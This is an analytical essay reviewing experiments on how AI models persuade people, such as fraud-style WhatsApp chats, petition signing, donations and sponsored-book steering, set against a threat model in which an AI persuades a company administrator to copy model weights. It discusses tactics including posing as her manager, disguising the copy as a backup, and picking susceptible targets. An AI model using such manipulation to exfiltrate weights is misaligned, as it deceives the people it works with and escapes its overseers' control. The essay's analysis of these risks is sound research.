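Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI is quietly manipulating our decisions") reports on an Anthropic experiment in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, an AI tool for programming and data analysis, to judge whether an invented farming cooperative's advice programme raised productivity. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the AI would favour. Analysts who already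 held a view switched 60% of the time when the AI opposed it, compared with 6% when the AI agreed. Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's.

That is much closer to a reliable effect than anything in Kalla's experiment, but the analysts had little reason to care which method they used. The researchers had also made the AI's preferences stronger than they might be in normal use. The AI had less influence on the final decision, where the analysts had their own results to go by. When it recommended extending the programme, 54% wanted to extend it, compared with 36% when it recommended against.

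These studies make it likely that rare exposure accounts for much of Kalla's small effect, because people can be steered covertly when they are already dealing with the subject, though his chatbot may also have argued weakly. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This supports Simon's view that attention is hard to get. Kalla's conclusion is less reassuring about an administrator who uses the AI at work, because the AI wouldn't have to wait eight weeks for a chance to mention access rules.

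The experiment also had no group that received eight weeks of covert argument and then an open attempt to persuade them. An AI might spend its first six days making a later request sound reasonable, without changing her answer to any survey question. Kalla's results show that covert argument does little when nothing follows it, but it is still unknown whether it prepares people for an open request.

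### Seven days of text messages

The experiment closest to the administrator's week is by Gressel and colleagues. On the seventh day an AI recommended an app, and 46% of the volunteers installed it. The researchers had asked the volunteers to chat on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners, the AI and a human, which comes to at least an hour and three-quarters with the AI over the week. They allowed only text messages.

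The AI followed a seven-day plan based on fraudsters' handbooks. It posed as a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, and usually wrote messages of 10 to 30 words. The software behind it summarised each day's chat so the AI could refer to earlier conversations, added typing errors and delays, and sent a friendly message after a long silence. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both old by late 2026. Even when the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, it recovered with a simple excuse.

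By the end, the volunteers trusted the AI more than the human. The clearest differences were in emotional trust and felt connection, while the AI's lead on reliability was small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called the conversation "almost addictive". So a week of friendly texting need not become boring, at least when the AI asks for nothing until the last day, but a week of arguing about model weights might be much harder to sit through.

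The experiment doesn't show how much the week contributed to the 46% success rate, because nobody received the AI's recommendation after a single conversation. Perhaps 40% would have installed the app on the first day, or perhaps only 5%, so the other six days could account for very little of the result or nearly all of it. Adding a comparison group that received the recommendation on the first day would answer this, but it would require many more people. The researchers would need about 85 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 46%.

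The human partners had the same seven days and persuaded only about 18% of volunteers, which shows that time alone doesn't persuade many people. The comparison with the AI isn't entirely fair, though, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different excuse, and some volunteers may have had more use for one than the other. With only 22 volunteers, a gap of about ten installations to four could also be luck. Chance would produce a gap at least that large between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers installed both apps.

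The success rate also leaves out people who stopped talking. Of the 32 volunteers who began the main study, ten withdrew because of time or interest. Excluding them makes sense for measuring trust after a full week, but an AI that has to persuade one particular person fails if that person loses interest before the week ends. The AI succeeded with about 31% of the original 32. Some of the ten might have stayed if the study had not required them to talk to two strangers every day. But the daily minimum also kept people talking who might otherwise have ignored the AI, so the rate for an unsolicited approach could well be lower.

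Real fraudsters usually spend weeks or months building trust before a senior colleague takes over and asks for money. Victims then make a small investment, see an apparent profit and often withdraw some of it, which gives them a reason to risk more. This is again a series of small requests, with a reward at each step. Fraudsters pay for every extra week of work, so their choice to take longer than a week suggests that the time helps them. But they spend part of that time screening people rather than making the same person more willing.

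### When the AI keeps asking

Spending a week building a friendship before making one request is very different from making requests every day. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested repeated attempts within a single quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with a partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest.

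When Claude argued for an answer, participants gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

Oddly, the human persuaders were wrong just as often but didn't see the same decline. Claude's messages expressed more conviction, and people may lose more trust in a confident adviser who turns out to be wrong. If so, the confidence that makes an AI persuasive in its first conversation could make it less persuasive by the fifth. The quiz is still a poor model of the administrator's week, because all ten attempts came in one sitting and an AI that is wrong half the time is unusually easy to catch. An AI trying to get one thing from her could be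 honest and useful until the last day, so she would have no earlier lies to hold against it.

The quiz therefore counts mainly against an AI that keeps pressing dubious claims. It somewhat supports the version of the model in which later sessions close less of the gap. But it doesn't show how fast the fraction closed per session falls when the AI is honest, or whether that fraction recovers after a night's rest.

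### How long a changed opinion lasts

An AI could also gain from a week if opinions it changed on Monday stayed changed until Friday, so that each conversation started where the last one ended. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. David Rand, who worked on that research and on the studies of voters, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. He added that in social science, evidence of effects lasting a month is "comparatively rare".

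If the effect faded at a steady rate, 40% remaining after 30 days would mean losing about 3% of what was left each day, the rate in the table above. About 81% would remain after a week. The true figure could be lower, because people may forget fastest at the start. But in *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, participants talked to a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade or a legal market in kidneys, and most of the changes in their attitudes remained a week later.

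A changed opinion may grow stronger over time. In Becker (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger at a follow-up over the next two weeks. People may have kept thinking about the scenarios and found more reasons for their new view. With only 53 participants, though, this result is much weaker evidence than Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that opinion changes decay.

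Fading is therefore a minor obstacle over seven days, and it matters even less if the AI talks to the administrator every day. It matters more if she agrees on Monday to something she can't do until Friday, because she has four days to change her mind. An AI trying to get her to copy the files would be more likely to succeed if it made its strongest case when she was at her desk and could copy them immediately.

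## From a changed opinion to a consequential act

The administrator might agree with the AI's best argument and still do nothing. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't show how often that happens, because they end when people rate their opinions a second time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions.

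### How the researchers counted signatures

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight petitions run by British organisations, on subjects such as nuclear war, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs. Most participants then chatted with an AI, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. These conversations averaged about seven minutes. A control group of about one in five participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

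Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could then go to a web page, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. This is a much better test than asking people what they would do, because the signatures were real and the organisations could email the people who signed.

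The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used different persuasion strategies and some different models and petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in those six months. Both effects are at least as large as many that other researchers have found for canvassers and direct messages. But a rise of 19.7 points could mean that the AI changed the behavior of only about one person in five, which is far from reliable persuasion.

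### The best arguments didn't produce the most signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. The correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

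These correlations are between versions of the AI, so a person's opinion could still influence whether that person acts. Suppose that, under every strategy, people persuaded to support a petition are twice as likely to sign it as those who remain opposed. Opinion change and signing could still be uncorrelated across strategies if the ones that convert the fewest opponents get enough extra signatures from existing supporters to make up the difference.

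The correlations are also very uncertain because there were so few versions. A rough 95% range for the true correlation is about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. Each of the 15 versions had only about 430 participants, so chance alone would typically move its measured effect on signing by around 2 percentage points, and such noise tends to hide a correlation. A moderate link between the two effects is therefore still possible, though a very strong one is unlikely, at least in the first experiment.

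The results for factual persuasion strengthen the evidence that larger changes in opinion don't necessarily lead to more action. In the first experiment, telling the AI to focus on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the two approaches raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was again among the best at changing opinions, but it ranked last of the eight strategies at producing signatures.

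Presenting facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, but it had no advantage over the other strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific promises raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points.

Participants' own reports fit this pattern. Versions that participants said they learned more from also tended to change opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations with signing were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

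In the experiments with champion debaters, the AI seemed to win by supplying more factual claims. That advantage might not help much when the goal is to get the administrator to do something. A company that tested its models only on how much they changed people's opinions could also misidentify the most dangerous one.

### People who already agreed

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. People counted as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale. Supporters had little room to move up that scale, but a check suggested that this didn't explain the pattern. The researchers hadn't committed to this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main results.

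This makes sense, though, because someone who has always disliked factory farming doesn't need an argument against it but may never have signed a petition. The control group had the same chance to sign, so the AI must have done more than present the petition. It may have made the cause feel urgent, or made it awkward to refuse after seven minutes of agreement.

For the company, this means that the employee whose opinion an AI can change most may not be the one most likely to act. Suppose one administrator believes that powerful models should stay private, and her colleague has argued for years that they should belong to everyone. An AI might change her opinion a lot without getting her to copy the model weights. It might not change his opinion at all, yet have a better chance of getting him to copy them. But he has presumably had both the opinion and the access for years without acting, and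 copying the weights is illegal, unlike expressing a view by signing a petition.

### Giving money

People can sign a petition just to be agreeable, but a donation costs them money. The latest version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the study with champion debaters, describes its donation experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

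People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus than a control group did, or about 21p more. People who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group. The AI's effect was about three times as large, even though the canvassers knew the cause well. However, the canvassers had to work by text, and the AI could write far faster.

Part of the AI's lead came from getting more people to give. The share who gave anything was 6.0 points higher than with the canvassers. But the AI's donors also gave 12.9 points more of their bonus on average, so much of its lead came from larger donations by people who were willing to give. Similarly, with petitions, the AI had the most effect on the behaviour of people who were already sympathetic. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that language models outperformed humans at asking for donations.

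The AppcoUK results are compatible with the petition results because the AI in the AppcoUK experiment used facts about what a donation would achieve, while the strategy that came last in the petition experiment used facts about the issue itself. Telling a person that their gift will pay for a child's meals gives them a reason to act now, whereas telling them that child poverty has risen may only give them a reason to worry.

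About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. If the effect faded, that would matter to a charity that wanted regular donors, but not to an AI that had already got the one irreversible act it needed from the administrator.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied an act with even lower stakes. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to an AI that tried to steer them towards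 sponsored books.

An AI that listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally reached a rate of only 26.8%, so nearly all the difference came from what the AI wrote. Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people about the promotion left the rate at 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the AI to hide its intent cut the rate to 40.7%, probably because the AI then argued less hard. It played down the other books less and tailored its pitch to the reader less.

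After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI created genuine conviction, since people it had steered were as attached to their choices as anyone else. It seems at least as plausible that the AI steered people between books they liked about equally. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group took the dollar, so few of them can have cared much which book they got.

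After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade. Most of those who had wanted their book still did.

The experiment is a good model of a decision the target was going to make anyway. For example, if the administrator asks the AI which of five backup services to use, and the AI controls one of them, it only needs to influence a choice she considers unimportant. She would then hand over the files without deciding to break any rule.

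### A scale of cost

The table ranks these acts by how much they require of the person, to show how demanding an act the evidence covers. It also includes the case in which an AI recommended an app after a week of text messages.

| Act | Cost to the person | What experiments with AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a promoted book | Almost nothing | 61% did so with a persuasive AI, 22% with ordinary search |
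| Installing a harmless app | A minute or two | 46% installed the AI's app, 18% the human's |
| Signing a petition | Name, email address and some unwanted emails | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed |
| Giving away part of a bonus | At most £1 | 21p more given per person |
| Knowingly breaking a minor rule at work | Perhaps a warning | No comparable experiment |
| Copying a model's weights | Career, and perhaps liberty | No comparable experiment |

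The results don't show a smooth decline in the AI's effect as the acts become more demanding, because the experiments used different measures and gave the AI different instructions. In the first petition experiment, people could also give money, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave only 4.9 points more of their bonus, but that AI had been trying to get them to sign the petition. In the donation experiment, the AI asked for money, and the effect was more than four times as large.

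This scale ranks acts by how serious the target expects the consequences to be. An employee who types a password into a fake login page may do the company enormous harm, but she thinks she is only logging in. An AI could move the act at the bottom of the table to near the top by deceiving the administrator about what the script does. The dispute about acts with serious consequences is therefore mainly about requests that the target understands.

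### From cheap acts to costly ones

An AI that can get signatures and donations won't necessarily be able to get the files. A simple model shows why. Suppose people's readiness to do something follows a bell curve, and a person acts if their readiness is above some threshold, which is higher for more demanding acts. Suppose also that 30% of people would sign a petition without the AI and 50% sign after talking to it. The AI has then increased everyone's readiness by about 0.52 standard deviations.

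For an act that only one person in a thousand would otherwise do, the same increase raises the rate to about one in 200. That is five times as high, but 99.5% of people still refuse. To get nine people in ten to do it, the AI would need to increase readiness by about 4.4 standard deviations, more than eight times the original increase. An AI that increases readiness by the same amount in both cases could therefore be impressive at collecting signatures but almost useless for persuading one administrator to do something so unlikely.

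But if 100 people at a company had access and acted independently, the same increase would raise the chance of losing the files from about 10% to 40%.

Success with small acts is still some evidence about consequential ones. In this model, an AI that makes someone readier to do one also makes them readier to do the other, and a better AI would increase both kinds of readiness. The increase could be larger for a consequential request, if the AI spent a week on it instead of seven minutes, or smaller, because people think harder when they have more to lose. The experiments don't show which. Research on human persuaders gives some idea of how people get from small acts to consequential ones.

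### Small first requests

One possible route is for a small act to make a more demanding one more likely. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) followed their experiment with the household cupboards by asking other Californians to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those whom a different person had earlier asked to display a small road-safety sign.

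Textbooks usually explain the result by saying that agreeing to the small sign changed how people saw themselves. But a psychology blog from the publisher Macmillan Learning points out that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who received the small request, whether or not they agreed, and didn't report how many did. Counting everyone makes the comparison fairer because it avoids selecting the most helpful people, but it leaves open whether agreeing to the small request caused the result.

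Later results have been much weaker, and no later study has matched the size of the original effect. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports an attempt to repeat the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request helped in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, which combined many earlier experiments, found a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to a larger one, even in the best conditions. If half of all people agreed overall, about 58% would agree after the small request and 42% without it. Making a small request first worked only when the requests helped others or served a good cause, and the effect depended on whether people were rewarded for the first favour.

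The administrator's AI would therefore have to present copying the files as a good deed, and the favours it did for her during the week might weaken the effect of any small request. Burger (1999) argues in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* that a small first request triggers several psychological processes. Some, such as a wish to be consistent, make people more likely to agree to the next request, but resentment of pressure makes them less likely to. The petition experiment is some evidence that small commitments aren't especially effective for an AI either, since building up a series of promises worked only slightly better than most other strategies.

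### Obedience

The best-known evidence that ordinary people will do terrible things on request comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. At Yale in the early 1960s, he told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage in small steps up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but in the first version of the experiment 65% of volunteers continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked beforehand had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

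That is a strong reason to doubt that people would refuse a request with serious consequences. The volunteers acted without having to be convinced that hurting people was right, and many protested while they carried on.

Critics doubt that the volunteers were as obedient as they seemed. Martin Orne, who ran the hypnosis experiment with the snake and the acid, argued that many must have guessed that nobody was being hurt. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reexamined Milgram's records and found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Recordings also show the experimenter pressing people well beyond his script. But when Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in a study published in 2009, 70% of people were ready to continue past 150 volts, where he stopped them for ethical reasons. The original figure of 65% probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly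 harm a stranger, but the estimate of one in a thousand was surely much too low.

Milgram's variations are more useful for thinking about an AI. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. Some secretly gave weaker shocks while assuring him that they were following instructions. An AI in a chat window is more like the voice on the telephone, and the administrator could easily tell it that she had copied the files when she hadn't.

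The volunteers also risked nothing by obeying except a bad conscience, whereas the administrator risks her career. But if an AI convincingly posed as her manager, she could come to think that refusing would endanger her job. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that, of the manipulative approaches tested, appeals to authority and emotion affected people's behaviour most, and that some of the effect remained a week later. A false claim of authority could therefore be more dangerous than any argument about open models, though the company could defend against it fairly easily by having her confirm such orders in person.

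### A decision that went to the highest bidder

The writer who let a crowd of bettors lobby him for a month shows in more detail how someone gives in. His case is less dramatic than Milgram's, but he faced a real decision that he had promised to make the other way. Early on, people argued that settling the question as "yes" would be more fun or more educational. Others threatened to give his site bad ratings, offered him play money or sent pictures of cats. None of this worked, but he said that $10,000 in extra donations to charity would be enough.

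He settled for the $4,000, although he thought perhaps half of it would have gone to charity anyway. Money clearly influenced him more than argument did. One reader said the experiment had revealed only that his price was low.

Money played a part, but the writer gave most of the credit to one persistent user, who posted long messages every day, some written with AI, and searched the writer's online history for personal details to mention. The two eventually met, and the user turned out to be pleasant. The user also had a side bet with his son on the result, which the writer found oddly persuasive. By the last day, the writer expected to feel guilty whichever way he decided.

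He gave in because of written pledges of money, which donors later honoured. An AI can write a pledge too, so having no money may be less of a handicap than the sceptics' trade argument suggests. But he had reason to trust these donors, because he worked for the site and knew its users. The administrator would have much less reason to believe an AI that promised her $4,000, and she would probably want far more than that for the files.

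### Acts without conviction

He seems to have given in without deciding that "yes" was the right answer. Most of the petition supporters who signed also held their opinions already, and many of Milgram's volunteers disapproved of what they were doing. So an AI can sometimes get a person to act without changing what they believe.

People may also change their minds without acting on it, and most probably don't act when doing so requires sacrifice or risk. Suppose an AI wins over 48% of people who start out opposed to making models public, the rate at which AI won over opponents on British policy questions. Suppose also that one in 50 of the people it wins over would copy the files, as would one in 200 of the rest. The AI would then get the files from about 1.2% of the whole group. Even if it won over everyone, the figure would be only 2%.

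To do much better, the AI would have to make the act itself easier. It could disguise the copy as a backup, claim that the administrator's manager had ordered it, or offer her something she wanted. None of these requires her to change her mind about open models, so her company could check her opinion every evening that week, find no change, and still lose the files.

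## Temperament and other differences between people

Two administrators could have the same opinion about open models and react differently to a message supposedly from their manager. One might copy the files, while the other calls to check. If temperament explains that difference, some kinds of people may be easier to persuade than others. An AI with a hundred possible targets could then look for those people, and would need far fewer attempts than if everyone were about equally persuadable.

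In the 1950s, psychologists at Yale looked for people who are easy to persuade in general. *Personality and Persuasibility* (1959), a collection of their work edited by Carl Hovland and Irving Janis, defines general persuasibility as a readiness to accept influence regardless of who is speaking and what they are arguing for. A woman who believes whatever her doctor tells her doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a man who changes his mind about farm subsidies because he has never thought about them.

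### Taking in a message and yielding to it

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model that could explain why studies of personality and persuasion kept contradicting each other. In the model's simplest form, a message influences someone only if she takes it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and then yields to it. The chance that it influences her is therefore the chance that she takes it in multiplied by the chance that she then yields. Many traits raise one of these chances and lower the other. For example, intelligence helps someone follow a complicated argument but also helps her find its flaws.

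The table uses invented numbers for three people with a low, medium and high level of such a trait. In the first case, they read a leaflet. In the second, someone patiently explains the same argument until nearly everyone understands it.

| Level of the trait | Yields if she takes it in | Takes in the leaflet | Leaflet influences her | Takes in the explanation | Explanation influences her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
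| Low | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

With the leaflet, the middle person is the easiest to influence, because the first person misses most of the argument and the third rejects it. With the patient explanation, all three understand the argument about equally well, so the person most inclined to yield is the easiest to influence. A chatbot is more like the explanation than the leaflet, since it can rephrase a point as often as the reader likes. If McGuire is right, traits that affect yielding should matter more when an AI has a week of conversation than when it has one page of text.

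In 1992 Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of earlier experiments on self-esteem and intelligence. People with moderate self-esteem changed their opinions more than people with low or high self-esteem, as in the leaflet case. Less intelligent people were easier to influence than more intelligent people, with no similar peak in the middle.

The model can explain both results because it predicts a peak only when some people have trouble taking in the message. But unless researchers measure understanding separately, they can make the model fit almost any result by choosing suitable numbers. The self-esteem result is also of little use for picking targets, because so many people have moderate self-esteem.

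### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

One recent paper makes a much stronger claim in its title, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). It analyses conversations between AI models and 770 Italian adults. A companion paper, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team collected the conversations.

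In spring 2025, each participant had four sessions with the same AI model, one week apart. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from Mistral. Each participant discussed the same topic every time, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their view, and each session had ten messages from each side.

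Before every session, participants answered short questionnaires about their personality, their trust in AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Afterwards they rated, on a 100-point scale, how strongly they held to their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their view. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity.

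People who started out strongly convinced mostly stayed that way, and the typical rating moved by only about 10 points from one week to the next. Reports of changed views varied much more. Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, with people who trusted it more reporting more change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking also reported more change.

The word "only" in the title makes a much stronger claim than this. If trusting participants reported an average change of 60 points and distrustful ones 30, trust would predict change very well, even though the distrustful participants had changed too. To show that an AI can persuade only susceptible people, the researchers would need to find a group whose views it didn't change at all.

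It is also unclear how hard the AI was trying to persuade participants. Hidden instructions told it to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, then to keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject, but didn't give it a position to argue for. Cards on the screen also encouraged participants to challenge what it wrote. An AI with these instructions might easily help someone improve their own argument, so the participants' stable convictions are weak evidence that an AI trying hard to persuade them would have failed.

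A bigger problem is that the participants judged for themselves how much they had changed. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) measured the opinions of 1,000 British people before and after they talked to GPT-5 for a few minutes about subjects such as taxing the rich. People rated the AI as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further when it disagreed. How persuaded people feel can therefore differ from how much their opinions change. An agreeable person may also tell a researcher that a conversation influenced them partly to be polite.

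Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) found something similar when they showed people information that conflicted with their views on the environment and the economy. Introverted and conscientious people were more likely to rate the information favourably but also more likely to keep their opinions. Agreeable people also resisted more, which is the opposite of what the Italian reports suggest. The two studies agree about extraversion, since introverts resisted in one and extraverts reported more change in the other.

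Every Italian participant talked to an AI about the assigned topic, so there was no comparison group. Someone who writes about climate change every week for a month may reconsider their views without talking to an AI. Agreeable and extraverted people might report more change after any conversation, including one with another person. A comparison with people who wrote about their topic alone for the same four sessions would show how much of the pattern is due to AI.

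The results also cover only 29% of the people who signed up. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. People who distrusted AI or found the sessions pointless probably had more reason to leave. If so, those who stayed were unusually receptive, and the average change they reported is too high for people in general. Losing the most distrustful people would also make trust look less important than it is, because the remaining participants would differ less in how much they trust AI.

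Even among those who stayed, it was hard to predict who would report a large change. A statistical model using everything the team had recorded, from personality to the emotional tone of the messages, explained 17% of the variation in reported change. A more flexible model did better, but its predictions were still typically off by about 25 points, compared with about 31 for guessing the average for everybody.

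The first model explained far more, 55%, once it allowed each participant a personal level that stayed the same for all four weeks. Some people therefore consistently reported more change than others, for reasons the questionnaires mostly didn't capture. They may really be easier to persuade, but some people put every slider further to the right, and some may have cared less about their topic from the start. Because nobody switched topics, the study can't separate these explanations.

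### A questionnaire for persuadability

The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which David Modic and colleagues published in 2018, tries to measure persuadability directly. Each of its ten parts covers a tendency that earlier research had linked to being easy to persuade, such as acting without planning, liking advertisements or avoiding effortful thought. The scores are based on how people describe themselves, not on whether anyone has seen them give in, and people aren't especially good at noticing when somebody has influenced them.

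Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared scores on the scale with what people did. In three experiments, American undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size (day 9, though many people are tempted to say day 5). The students then got advice on five of the questions, usually from GPT-4.5 in a conversation of up to five minutes, and answered those five again. The AI argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it, right or wrong.

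Within individual experiments, the scale predicted poorly and inconsistently who would adopt the adviser's answer. Across all three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Someone who scores higher than about 98% of people would be only about 16 percentage points more likely to adopt the answer than someone who scores lower than about 98%.

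A student's confidence in her first answer to a question mattered more than whether her personality was at one extreme of the scale or the other. Among students who started with the right answer, the AI could talk an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident into the wrong one, and 60% of those who were 90% confident.

Because the effect is small, an AI would gain little by using this questionnaire to choose its targets. Suppose the average administrator has a 2% chance of copying the files. If the odds rose with her score in the same proportion as in these experiments, an administrator two standard deviations above average would have about a 3% chance. Seeking out susceptible people would work much better if the AI could find people with a 20% chance, but this questionnaire would not identify them. An AI that had to guess people's scores from their messages would presumably do even worse.

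The students also filled in the scale after the conversations. Someone who had just learned that an adviser had talked her out of a correct answer might describe herself as more impulsive than she would have before, which would make the scale seem more predictive than it is. On the other hand, the students had nothing to lose by giving in, and temperament might matter more when people have something to lose.

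Most of the scale's predictive power came from need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. Students who enjoyed thinking were harder to persuade, but in Italy such people reported more change. McGuire's model may explain both results. People who enjoy thinking take in more of an argument but yield to less of it, so the result depends on what they find when they examine it. Careful thought could expose the false answers that the students' AI often defended. In Italy, the AI mostly commented on people's own reasoning, which gave thoughtful people useful material to consider.

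If this explanation is right, an administrator who enjoys thinking would be harder to persuade with a bad argument for copying the weights, and perhaps easier to persuade with a good one. But one of the two studies relied on people's own reports of change, so the studies may not actually contradict each other.

### Groups that move together

Other evidence suggests that people differ much less than this. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from a series of randomised experiments that almost everyone moves at least a little towards the information they receive, including information they dislike. He finds that people rarely if ever move the other way. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) drew similar conclusions from 20 survey experiments.

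Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data* gives Coppock's example of evidence that free school lunches reduce the number of pupils who drop out. Both supporters and opponents of free lunches become more favourable when they see it. To illustrate with invented numbers, supporters might go from 80 to 85 on a 100-point scale and opponents from 20 to 25. Both groups have moved "in the same direction by about the same amount", as Coppock puts it, so they are still 60 points apart.

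If this holds for AI conversations, the company should worry less about what kind of person its administrator is and more about how far she is from agreeing. A message that moves everyone by 5 points changes the answer only for people who were already within 5 points of saying yes. In *Conversation among critics*, a discussion of the book, the political scientist Jamie Druckman makes the related point that when people move together, the original gaps between them largely remain.

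Some of the results for AI appear to conflict with Coppock's claim, which is about people who receive the same information. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude moved opponents of lower college fees much further than supporters, but it gave the two groups opposite arguments, and one case may have been easier to make.

The more serious limit is that Coppock compares groups, and group averages can move in parallel even if individual members respond very differently. If a tenth of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents were extremely persuadable and nobody else moved, the two averages would still rise together. Comparing people by party, age or education won't reveal these individual differences unless persuadable people are more common in one of the groups.

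Researchers can look for hidden differences of this kind by checking how spread out the ratings are. If a message moves everybody equally, the ratings of those who saw it should be as spread out as those of a comparison group. If it moves half of them by 20 points and the rest not at all, a standard deviation of 20 would rise to about 22.4. Researchers would need around 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that increase. The method also assumes that how far people move is unrelated to where they start. If those furthest from the AI's position move most, the ratings may bunch together, which would hide the differences.

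Coppock's experiments mostly test information about public policy, and people may respond more similarly to facts than to other kinds of influence. Their responses to hypnosis, for example, differ a great deal. An AI that flatters the administrator or pretends to be her manager is using a kind of message that Coppock didn't test. His work is good evidence that no large group is immune to facts, but much weaker evidence that everyone is about equally likely to obey a false order.

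### The same people on different topics

Someone who changes her mind easily once may not be easy to persuade in general. Perhaps she had never thought about the subject, or the AI happened to use an argument that appealed to her. To show that persuadability is a lasting trait, researchers have to try to persuade the same people about several unrelated subjects, preferably months apart, and see whether the same ones keep changing their minds.

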